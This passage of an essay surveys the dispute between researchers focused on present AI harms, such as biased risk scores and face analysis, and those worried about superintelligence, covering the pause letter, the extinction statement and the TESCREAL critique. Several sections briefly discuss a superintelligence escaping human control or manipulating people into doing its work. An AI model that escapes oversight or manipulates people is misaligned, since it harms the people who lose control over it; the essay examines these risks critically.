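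Russell and colleagues defended the long-term research by comparing it to home insurance. Few people expect their house to burn down, but most pay a modest premium because the chance is not negligible. They added that experts have a poor record of ruling things out. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

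The insurance comparison is a good reason to spend something, but it does not help anyone decide how much. An insurer knows roughly how many houses burn down each year, and the policy promises a fixed payment, whereas a research grant buys an unknown reduction in a risk that nobody has measured. The Rutherford story has a similar weakness. We remember it because he was wrong, and nobody collects the cases in which experts rightly dismissed an idea. These weaknesses hardly matter for a modest sum, but they matter a great deal once someone proposes to give AI catastrophe priority over other problems.

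### Measured harm in systems already in use

The best-known finding about a system in use concerned COMPAS, Northpointe's program for scoring criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) described how ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, tested the program. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 pretrial cases, and matched them with criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted defendants as having reoffended if police arrested them again within two years, excluding minor offenses such as traffic tickets. They treated scores of 5 and above as "higher risk".

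ProPublica had the necessary two years of records for 7,214 people. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 805, or 45%, as higher risk. For white defendants who did not reoffend, the figure was 349 out of 1,488, or 23%. COMPAS made the opposite error more often with white defendants, rating 48% of white reoffenders as low risk, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders.

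Northpointe replied that the program was fair by another measure, because similar proportions of high-risk defendants in each group reoffended. ProPublica's own figures support this, with 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with higher-risk scores reoffending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right because they were measuring different things.

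The conflict arises because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for Black defendants in ProPublica's sample and 39% for white defendants. Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people each, and 500 people in group A and 300 in group B will reoffend. In both groups, the tool flags 72% of future reoffenders as high-risk, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In group A, it flags 600 people, of whom 360 reoffend, so it wrongly flags 240 of the 500 people who will not reoffend, or 48%. In group B, it flags 360 people, of whom 216 reoffend, so it wrongly flags 144 of the 700 who will not, or 21%. The groups are treated equally by Northpointe's measure, the share of flagged people who reoffend, even though the error rate ProPublica measured is more than twice as high in group A.

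In general, if *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *c* the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, then the share of harmless people with a high-risk label is

*f* = *c* × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v*.

If *c* and *v* are the same for both groups, the group with the higher *p* must have the higher *f*.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a broader result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions. First, within each group, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk should reoffend, and likewise for other scores. Second, people who do not reoffend should have the same average score in both groups. Third, people who do reoffend should also have the same average score in both groups. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts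 perfectly or the groups reoffend at equal rates, and a tool that nearly meets them must be close to one of these two cases. The proof covers any method of scoring, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risk from experience.

The theorem doesn't clear COMPAS, because someone still has to decide which errors to equalise. A county that buys its scores from a private company may leave that choice to the company without noticing. Northpointe's measure also depends on arrests. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, some of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects where police patrol, and a score that predicts arrests accurately will reproduce that part of the difference. ProPublica cites Canadian researchers who in 2013 raised a similar possibility about another risk score.

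The data also contained a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that the way ProPublica built its two-year sample inflated the share of reoffenders. A simple correction lowers that share from 45.1% to 36.2%. This changes the proportions Northpointe relied on but has little effect on the error rates ProPublica reported, so ProPublica's main charge stands.

A second influential study, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested face-analysis programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. In two existing test sets, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so good overall results could hide bad results for people with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden,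 and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type. The error rates in spring 2017 were as follows.

| | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% |

A company could truthfully have advertised its program as right about 90% of the time. But two of the three programs were wrong about a third of the time for darker-skinned women, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

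Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether better photographs from the European parliaments explained the pattern by looking separately at the South African portraits, which were as sharp as the European ones and included people of many skin types. The pattern remained. Microsoft's program made no mistakes there about men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. They did not blame skin colour alone, because it may go together with facial shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the companies' training data. Official portraits have good light and a face turned to the camera, so errors were probably more common on ordinary photographs. The study did not test whether programs can identify a particular person, which matters most when police search for a suspect.

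Both studies counted errors in named products, and anyone with the data could repeat the count. There was no superintelligence to test, so in 2016 the case for worrying about one rested mainly on arguments such as Bostrom's. Many people who had read the ProPublica study found it strange to worry about superintelligence first.

### The charge of distraction

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, was one of the first prominent critics. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng rejected the warnings of Hawking and Musk and saw no "realistic path" from the systems engineers were building to the dangers the two men described. The forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* quotes at length his best-known remark, a comparison with Mars. Ng said that in a few hundred years people may have settled Mars, and overpopulation and pollution there may be killing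 them, but it is "just not productive to work on that right now".

Ng did worry about jobs. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that he repeated the comparison with Mars while predicting that advanced robots would displace workers. By 2017 he had gone further, accusing people of using the hype about evil AI to "whitewash" the more serious issue of job displacement, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

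Ng's first argument, that nothing useful can be done yet, depends heavily on timing. He thought sentient AI might take hundreds or thousands of years, if it came at all. But an AI system does not need to be sentient to escape control, and the best systems of 2026 already match skilled people in software work. His comparison with overcrowding on Mars also assumes that the problem would grow slowly. Settlers would have decades to see crowding coming and build more housing, whereas Good and Bostrom feared that people might have very little time between the first signs of trouble and losing control. On the charge of whitewashing, some companies may have been glad to talk about robots instead of layoffs, but the document behind the 2015 letter puts jobs first.

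Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, made the classic form of the charge in a 2016 article for *The New York Times*, which *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) quotes as typical. Crawford complained that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences, and called this hand-wringing "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Crawford meant discrimination in the workplace, at home and in the courts, and cited ProPublica's findings among the evidence. In the same year Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo published an article in *Nature*, *There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research*, which both critics and supporters came to cite as a statement of the distraction argument.

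Crawford and Calo had good reason to think that people were neglecting systems already in use. ProPublica cites a review of 19 methods for predicting reoffending, which found that researchers had usually checked a method's validity in only one or two American studies, often conducted by the people who had developed it. Courts were using some of these scores to decide who went to jail. Anyone who cared about justice could reasonably ask why such little-studied methods attracted less interest than hypothetical machines.

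But the warnings about superintelligence can hardly have caused this neglect, because the review covered research up to March 2013, more than a year before Bostrom's book appeared. Policymakers were not preoccupied with the subject by 2016 either. Baum mentions a series of White House events that year at which many speakers wanted more emphasis on short-term concerns. The conferences that annoyed Crawford show that donors were interested in superintelligence, but not that the same donors would otherwise have paid for audits of risk scores. In 2016 nobody on either side had tested the claim, and studies that did so came only years later.

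### An argument about different questions

In the autumn of 2016, *MIT Technology Review* published an exchange in which the two sides addressed different questions. Etzioni argued that experts did not think superintelligence was a threat to humanity, citing a survey in which they did not expect it any time soon. In Baum's summary, Etzioni held that AI more than 25 years away is not worth attention. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had signed the 2015 letter, replied that superintelligence might well be a threat.

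According to Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Bostrom's case does not depend on superintelligence being near. His argument is about what would happen if people built it, so a survey about when that might happen can't refute it.

Timing could still have mattered if Etzioni had shown that early work would be wasted, or that a distant disaster matters much less than a present one. The second claim is hard to defend over such a short period. Discounted at 1% a year, a catastrophe in 25 years has about 78% of the weight of one today, and at 5% it has more than a quarter. So the disagreement was about how important the problem is and whether anyone can usefully work on it now, which is also how Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret it. Arguing about those questions directly would have been more useful, especially since Etzioni, Russell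 and Bostrom had all signed a letter calling for research that people could begin immediately.

### Drawing the line somewhere else

Baum (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, proposed that the two groups stop debating which threat was worse and take measures that would help with both. A longer 2018 paper calls the groups "presentists" and "futurists" and looks for the motives behind each position.

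Futurists have two quite different motivations. Some regard a machine with general intelligence as the great scientific goal of their field. Others begin with a moral concern for future generations and focus on AI because it might affect those generations more than anything else could. This second group weighs AI against nuclear war and global warming, and hardly considers biased software a competing priority. Baum admits that this can seem harsh. The principle that all lives count equally leads some people to oppose racial bias in sentencing and others to set it aside because future people are so much more numerous.

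Presentists also have mixed motives. Crawford and Ng, for example, ended up in the same camp for different reasons. Early researchers wrongly predicted human-level machines. Their successors came to see such talk as bad for the field's reputation, and some resent any mention of the subject. An engineer who feels this way may have no particular interest in discrimination.

Baum suggested two new factions, "societalists" and "intellectualists". Societalists want AI to benefit society, whether they think first of its use in criminal sentencing or of superintelligence, while intellectualists develop AI for its own sake. Baum also rewrote Crawford's passage to make "intellectual triumphalism" about AI the distraction, and listed both discrimination and existential threats among the problems it hides.

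Societalists could work together to make concern for society a normal part of an AI researcher's job, do technical research that applies to both weak and strong systems, and press governments to hire people who understand AI. Research on avoiding harmful side effects, for example, could help prevent a military drone from killing civilians near its target and a superintelligence that trades shares from attacking people. Baum advised starting with present problems in most cases, because they interest more researchers and officials, and because the habit of caring about consequences, if it lasts, will apply to much more powerful systems once they exist.

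This is sensible tactical advice, but it depends on the habit lasting and having time to spread. It also leaves the original quarrel unresolved, so it would continue within the new faction. Two societalists with one grant to award would still have to choose between an audit of risk scores and research on superintelligence, and Baum says only that such disagreement is normal politics. One of his examples of a lasting policy, a rule to choose the design that is "more beneficial to society", would not have settled whether Broward County should follow ProPublica's definition of fairness or Northpointe's. Baum's factions also have no obvious place for a company that builds AI mainly to make money.

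Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, looked instead for connections between the problems themselves. They argued that each camp could help its own work by reading the other's. Decisions on privacy or bias today create laws, research habits and partnerships that will still be in place when AI is far more capable. People who work on present harms could draw on the other camp's experience in forecasting and in planning for things that may never happen.

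The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes how biased software, unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies might together lock in more extreme inequality than today's. The article recommends studying the next 5 to 15 years, because researchers who look only at present systems react after the damage has begun, while those who look only at human-level AI have too little evidence to work with. For instance, an inspector of hiring software might ask whether the current version is fair and also what would happen if every large employer bought the same product.

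Some of the connections between present and future harms are weak. A better risk score for Broward County would help defendants there, but it probably wouldn't make a superintelligence easier to control. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh also give people who worry about the distant future an uncomfortable reason to care about present harms. If these people care about a wrongly jailed defendant only because of the precedent, defendants whose cases set no precedent can expect little help from them. Later writers went further and denied that present and future harms are separate problems.

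### Four dimensions in place of two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone blamed much of the trouble on the words "near-term" and "long-term", which people had used to mean several things at once. They separated four dimensions, each a matter of degree. *Capabilities* concerns whether the issue arises from current systems or much more advanced ones. *Impacts* concerns whether the effects on society are immediate or much further in the future. *Certainty* is how well people understand the issue, and *extremity* is the scale of the possible harm.

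Comparing three concerns shows why a single line from "near" to "long" is too simple. The first is a hiring tool that marks down women. The second is a state that uses cameras, phone records and face recognition to find and arrest its opponents so efficiently that nobody can remove it from power. The third is loss of control of a superintelligence.

| | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
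|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Current | Immediate: applicants lose jobs this month, though a bad start can hurt a whole career | High, because an auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex | Moderate: serious for each applicant, and larger if many employers use the same tool |
| Mass surveillance that entrenches a regime | Current, or somewhat better | Both: arrests begin at once, and the regime may last for generations | Mixed: people can document cameras and arrests, but not whether the regime will last | High: a whole country, and at worst a world government that nobody can overthrow |
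| Loss of control of a superintelligence | Far beyond today's | Permanent at worst, with a disputed starting date | Low: the evidence is mostly theory and tests on weaker systems | The highest: extinction or lasting disempowerment |

The hiring tool and the superintelligence differ on every dimension, which may be why each camp liked to use one of them as its example. Surveillance needs technology similar to the hiring tool's but could have effects similar to the superintelligence's. A researcher who divides the field into near-term and long-term issues might put it on either side, or overlook it. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought people were neglecting cases like this, in which fairly ordinary systems have lasting effects, and they focused much of their own work on such cases.

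The surveillance row also shows a fault in the scheme, which uses a single dimension, "impacts", for both when an effect begins and how long it lasts. Prunkl and Whittlestone list these as separate things that people confuse, but then combine them. An arrest tomorrow that leads to fifty years of dictatorship is near if judged by when its effects begin and distant if judged by how long they last. A fifth dimension would solve this without complicating the scheme much.

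A larger difficulty is that people must agree on the facts before they can agree where a concern belongs. Ng, unlike Bostrom, would have put loss of control centuries away. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept this difficulty and hope that such arguments will be productive because people will know what they are arguing about. The dimensions might well have helped Etzioni say outright that he doubted the certainty of the danger, not its extremity.

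Clearer terms can expose a moral disagreement, but they can't settle it or tell anyone what to do. The most certain problems are often not the most extreme, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension is a central cause of the division. Two people can agree on how certain and how extreme each problem is and still disagree about which to work on, because one thinks we should first help those who are worst off today and the other wants to prevent the largest possible loss.

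### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, concluded that people need not settle the dispute between the two camps before they act. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people support the same measure for different reasons and postpone the argument about those reasons. This makes sense when the disagreement is hard to resolve and the practical matter is urgent. The standard example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments with very different philosophies accepted.

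Stix and Maas suggested several areas in which the two camps could do the same. Both might want AI researchers to think about misuse before they publish, one because criminals could exploit a new language model and the other because openness could become dangerous with much more advanced systems. Both have reasons to regulate military AI and to fight AI-generated disinformation. Surveillance, the middle row of the table, may be the best example. A lawyer and a longtermist could draft the same law against it, the lawyer because it invades the privacy of people alive today and the longtermist because it could allow one generation to impose its values on all later ones.

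Stix and Maas used historical cases to show the benefits of unity. In the 1970s, biologists who were worried about the hazards of recombining DNA met at Asilomar in California and agreed on common standards. American scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few concrete aims, built relationships with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the 1972 treaty that limited such defences. In nanotechnology, by contrast, a public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the field to a caricature. Stix and Maas feared that policymakers would likewise see the two camps worried about AI as competing interest groups and take neither seriously.

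Stix and Maas chose their three cases themselves, so the cases are weak evidence. Most participants at Asilomar belonged to one profession and were discussing one technique, whereas the AI camps disagreed about what the problem was. Stix and Maas also mention that scientists' early efforts to place nuclear weapons under international control failed, so a respected group with an urgent cause does not always succeed. Still, their fear that the camps would look like rival lobbies was reasonable. If one expert tells a minister that bias is trivial and another says that extinction is science fiction, the minister's easiest option is to do nothing.

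Stix and Maas acknowledged weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement of this kind may break down when the technology changes, and the camps won't know in advance where, because they haven't discussed their reasons. If they settle too quickly on one policy, they may miss a better one that further argument would have produced. The worst result would be an agreement on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI", which commits nobody to anything and hides the disagreement. Stix and Maas therefore wanted agreements to name concrete measures.

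Even a concrete measure can divide people once they think it through. Suppose both camps back a rule requiring face recognition to be equally accurate for everyone. Someone who objects only to police arresting innocent Black women because of false matches would consider the problem solved if a company eliminated the errors. But someone who fears a permanent dictatorship would think the company had made the problem worse, because the cameras would now recognise every opponent of the regime equally well.

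## Chatbots, open letters and the charge of distraction, 2021 to 2024

Until 2022, the people who argued about whether superintelligence distracts from biased software mostly worked at universities or technology companies. The argument reached a wider public after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model that anyone could talk to on a website. A *language model* learns from a huge quantity of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions one after another. Millions of people saw ChatGPT write decent essays and also invent facts. Some concluded that far more dangerous machines were coming, while others concluded that companies were already selling a harmful product.

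### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues had made the case against such systems almost two years earlier. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), they asked whether language models can be too big. BERT, a Google model from 2019, had 340 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Switch-C, from early 2021, had 1.57 trillion, more than 4,000 times as many.

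"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the term "stochastic parrot" for a language model because it haphazardly stitches together bits of language it has seen, using probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning themselves, as they do with any fluent text in a language they know. Weizenbaum had seen people do the same with ELIZA.

Bender and colleagues objected to the models' carbon emissions and training data as well as their output. Training one model while searching for the best design had emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which the sea may cover by 2100, to suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody was building anything similar in Dhivehi, the language spoken there. The training text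 came from the internet, where young people and people from rich countries are overrepresented, and there was too much of it to document. They wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document properly.

Fluent text can also hide mistakes. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". Bender and colleagues worried, much as Weizenbaum had in 1972, that such text enters conversations without anyone being accountable for it.

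The paper also contains a distraction argument, though it is aimed at other language researchers. It holds that trying to get large models to pass tests of understanding took effort away from methods that might capture meaning, or that work with small, carefully chosen data. This part of the paper has aged worst, because developers have since built systems on large language models that match skilled people at much software work, so the approach was hardly a dead end. Developers also now train models on problems with checkable answers, which the 2021 definition of a stochastic parrot leaves out. But the complaints about undocumented data and about who bears the burdens of the models would stand even if the models fully understood language.

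Gebru, who co-wrote the *Gender Shades* study, was co-leading Google's ethical AI team when she announced in December 2020 that the company had forced her out. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes two emails that give opposing accounts. Gebru wrote that she had told the company's publicity and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. She said a senior manager then told her to retract it by the following week. By her account, the reasons were in a confidential document that her own manager could read to her, and she was not allowed to know who had written it.

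Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, wrote that reviewers had received the paper one day before the deadline instead of two weeks. He also thought it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Dean said Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google named everyone it had consulted, and that Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru said Google had fired her.

Outsiders can't tell from two emails who broke which rule, but Dean's criticism of the literature review was unusual. A Google researcher in Montreal said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) notes that the draft had 128 references and did mention research on smaller models. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest. In February 2021, Google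 also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, who appears on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to Fortune (2021), the company accused her of removing confidential documents.

The episode helps explain the anger of 2023. Researchers who had described the harms of language models had lost their jobs at a company that profited from such models, so they were unlikely to be impressed when the heads of AI companies, including Google DeepMind, presented themselves as worried about humanity.

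### The pause letter

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open letter brought the two camps into direct conflict. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write safety rules under which new systems would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. Other AI research could continue. The letter has more than 31,000 signatures, but no leading lab paused.

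The letter listed risks ranging from propaganda and job losses to nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Its demands were more ordinary and included AI regulators, independent audits, marks to distinguish synthetic from real media, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. The first work it cited in support was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

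Gebru, Bender and colleagues did not want to be on that list. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology and complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, among which they counted companies exploiting workers and taking other people's data, the spread of synthetic media, and a few people gaining too much power. They wanted laws that would make developers disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted a say for the people affected, such as workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of chatbots. Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing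 their research*.

The letter did touch on present harms when it asked whether machines should flood people's information channels with propaganda, and its proposals to mark synthetic media and make companies liable would help with that. But it offered nothing to the workers who filter chatbot output or the artists whose pictures the developers had taken. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) answered that present harms deserved work too and that the two tasks were "not mutually exclusive", and pointed to the institute's support for the European Union's AI Act. In October 2023, the institute also joined the group Encode Justice in another letter, on licensing AI, which dealt with present harms and future threats together.

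Mitchell also said it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute proposed using the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in for power. A government could enforce such a limit, but a developer who found a more efficient method could build a more powerful system without exceeding it.

Both groups wanted synthetic media to be marked, companies to pay for the harm they cause, and developers to show outsiders more of what they do. Two years earlier, Stix and Maas had recommended a similar kind of agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. But Gebru and colleagues believed the reasons themselves did damage, because talk of "powerful digital minds" made the products look better than they were.

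### One sentence about extinction

In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, warned publicly about where AI was heading. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and focus on present problems.

Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence declaration that reducing the danger of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", on a par with other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, but no leader of Meta signed.

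A sentence this short can attract many signatures because it leaves out most of what the signatories disagree about. One signatory might want a pause, another more research and a third a licence for his own company. The statement also leaves out present harms. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, mentioned misinformation and malicious use in the press release and said that governments should "also" confront the threat to human existence, but anyone who read only the statement learned only about extinction.

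In June, the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price later wrote the best-known reply. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editorial as dismissing "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and comparing them to a magician's sleight of hand. The editors also thought that the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

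### The distraction argument step by step

The most careful statement of the distraction argument from this period is an essay by four researchers, three at universities in Montreal and one at Google. The argument of Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, comes down to this:

1. Society has a limited supply of attention, money and political will for dealing with the dangers of AI.
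2. Public warnings about extinction use up some of the supply that would otherwise go to present harms.
3. That part of the supply would do more good if people spent it on present harms, which are well documented, than on a very unlikely catastrophe.
4. Therefore, society should not make extinction from AI a global priority.

Richards and colleagues think most people who warn about existential risk from AI are sincere, and they want some research on it to continue, but they object to ranking it with pandemics and nuclear war.

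Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a year on the dangers of AI, all about present harms. Then extinction becomes a big story, the total rises to 200, and 80 of them are about extinction. Present harms now get 120 articles, more than before, although their share has fallen from 100% to 60%. If the total rises only to 120 and 40 are about extinction, present harms get 80 and have lost out. In general, if the total grows by a fraction *g* and extinction takes a share *s* of the new total, present harms lose coverage only if

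*s* > *g* / (1 + *g*).

When total coverage doubles, present harms get less coverage than before only if extinction takes up more than half of the new total. This comparison is incomplete, because coverage of present harms might have grown to 150 articles without any talk of extinction. Proving distraction requires knowing what would have happened without that talk, and in 2023 nobody knew. Researchers have since tested the distraction claim with experiments and news records.

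Premise 3 depends on how unlikely extinction is. Richards and colleagues argue that an AI system would need people until machines ran the mines, power plants, chip factories and shipping. They say humanity would pass several visible checkpoints on the way to such an economy and could intervene at each. The same is true, in their view, of giving AI control of weapons of mass destruction. They admit that a superintelligence might manipulate people into doing its work, and recommend teaching the public to resist manipulation, as companies teach employees to resist fraudulent emails.

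This is a good argument against extinction by surprise, but it depends on people stopping at the checkpoints. A firm that has just automated its factory at great expense will want to run it, especially if its rivals are doing the same. Richards and colleagues also compare AI risk with asteroid defence, which gets little money because a large impact is improbable. But astronomers can track large asteroids and estimate the odds of an impact, and nobody can do that for AI.

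They also claim that making existential risk a priority may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". If attention is limited, this can't be quite right, since a researcher who audits hiring software all week isn't studying loss of control. They can fairly claim that some work on present harms also reduces later dangers, though many present harms have no such connection. Better methods for detecting manipulation, for example, would be useful against both a human scammer and a superintelligence.

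### What the warnings might displace

Many people who call existential risk a distraction have different things in mind, and evidence for one version may be useless for another.

One version of the distraction charge concerns the public. Richards and colleagues note that people take cues from each other about what to focus on, so a frightening story can crowd out duller ones. This is plausible for a single front page. Over a year, whether it happens depends on *g* and *s*, because people drawn to reading about AI by extinction risk may go on to read about fake images. Richards and colleagues accept that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers and the public to AI safety, but they worry that such an emotive issue may backfire.

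Academics have limited working hours, so research on bias loses out if a good researcher leaves it to work on superintelligence. Whether it also loses money depends on the donor. Someone who gives to prevent extinction may have no interest in research on hiring software and might otherwise have funded work on pandemics.

The version about lawmakers seems the strongest of these, since a parliament can't easily double the number of laws it passes. Richards and colleagues add that rules for one danger may get in the way of rules for another. A ban on publishing powerful models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it would also stop outsiders from checking the models for bias, and it might protect the largest companies from competition. The ban would do this harm even if lawmakers had unlimited time, so someone has to compare the effects of the particular rule, which is different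 from deciding which danger deserves more attention.

Gebru and colleagues also worried that when people describe AI as an agent with plans of its own, they may forget that a company built it, chose its training data and put it on sale. They wrote that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". They are right, but people can fear losing control of AI and still hold its builders accountable. If a tiger escapes from a private zoo and mauls someone, the owner can't avoid blame by saying that the tiger acted on its own. Most people would blame the owner more for keeping an animal so hard to control. The pause letter, which warned about digital minds, also called for liability.

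### Who gains from the warning

*Nature*'s editors also charged that fear of AI is good for business. An investor who hears that a product might end the world may well conclude that it is powerful. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) develops this idea for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, the industry's usual name for highly capable AI. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but promises that AGI will transform civilisation at some unspecified date are almost impossible to check, so they can keep attracting money for years. On this account, investors who present themselves as protectors of humanity's future can describe an extreme gamble as a moral duty.

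Belsunces Gonçalves calls the paper theoretical, and it relies on public statements by industry leaders. Such statements can show how companies talk about AGI, but not how much of the investment depended on that talk. The promises have also become easier to check, because METR's time horizons, despite their limits, give investors better evidence than predictions alone.

Critics make two incompatible claims about how fear of an all-powerful machine affects regulation. *Nature*'s editors thought it weakens the case for regulation. Others suspect large firms of using it to get regulation, in the form of licences that smaller rivals can't afford. Either could happen in a particular case. But the moratorium proposed in the pause letter would have stopped the leading companies from training their next models, so it was probably not meant to benefit them.

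Suppose, though, that the company heads who signed the statement did so entirely out of self-interest. This would make their word worth less, but would tell us nothing about whether the danger is real. Imagine someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone. An expert with nothing to gain would issue a warning in 60% of cases if the danger were real and in 20% if it weren't. On hearing the warning, the listener should raise the estimate to

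0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%.

Now suppose a company head would issue the warning in 60% of cases whether or not the danger were real. The listener's estimate of the danger should then stay at 10%. The company head's self-interest makes the warning useless as evidence, but it gives the listener no reason to go below 10%.

The listener should therefore look for people with less to gain. Hinton had given up his position at Google, and Bengio and Russell were university professors. But Gebru and colleagues described academics, too, as largely "financially beholden to Silicon Valley". That may be true, but it means financial interest cannot help the listener choose between the camps. By then Mitchell worked for Hugging Face, and one of the four people who wrote against making extinction a priority was a vice president at Google. Wiener and Turing had published similar warnings long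 before there were AI companies to invest in.

### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went beyond commercial motives. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they asked why anyone would want to build AGI in the first place. Their answer was a group of seven overlapping ideologies that they call TESCREAL, after the initials. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical essay, explains them roughly as follows:

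- Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, for example with much longer lives or new senses.
- Extropians want people to settle space and become, or create, many kinds of posthuman minds, and cosmists want nearly the same.
- Singularitarians expect humans to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Rationalists, in this sense, belong to a community that tries to reason and decide better.
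- Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible on the basis of evidence.
- Longtermists give great weight to the far future.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, Gebru and Torres, a former longtermist, trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their account of two waves. The early eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and governments sterilised people against their will. A later wave hoped to improve it through genetic engineering and other technology. Part of the link is the biologist Julian Huxley, a leading figure in British eugenics who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957.

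Gebru and Torres argue that old prejudices about race, class and disability survived along with the hope of a superior kind of being. In their view, people who speak of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" use these words to avoid answering for systems that hurt marginalised groups. They apply this argument to both enthusiasts and alarmists. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* presents the quarrel between AI "boosters" and "doomers" as one between people with common origins.

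Brennan thinks this last point is partly right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and Marc Andreessen, an investor who wrote an accelerationist manifesto in 2023, agree on very little, but both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon become very strange and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. An outsider who doesn't know this will find their argument hard to follow. Brennan compares their dispute to American politics, in which both parties take elections and free speech for granted.

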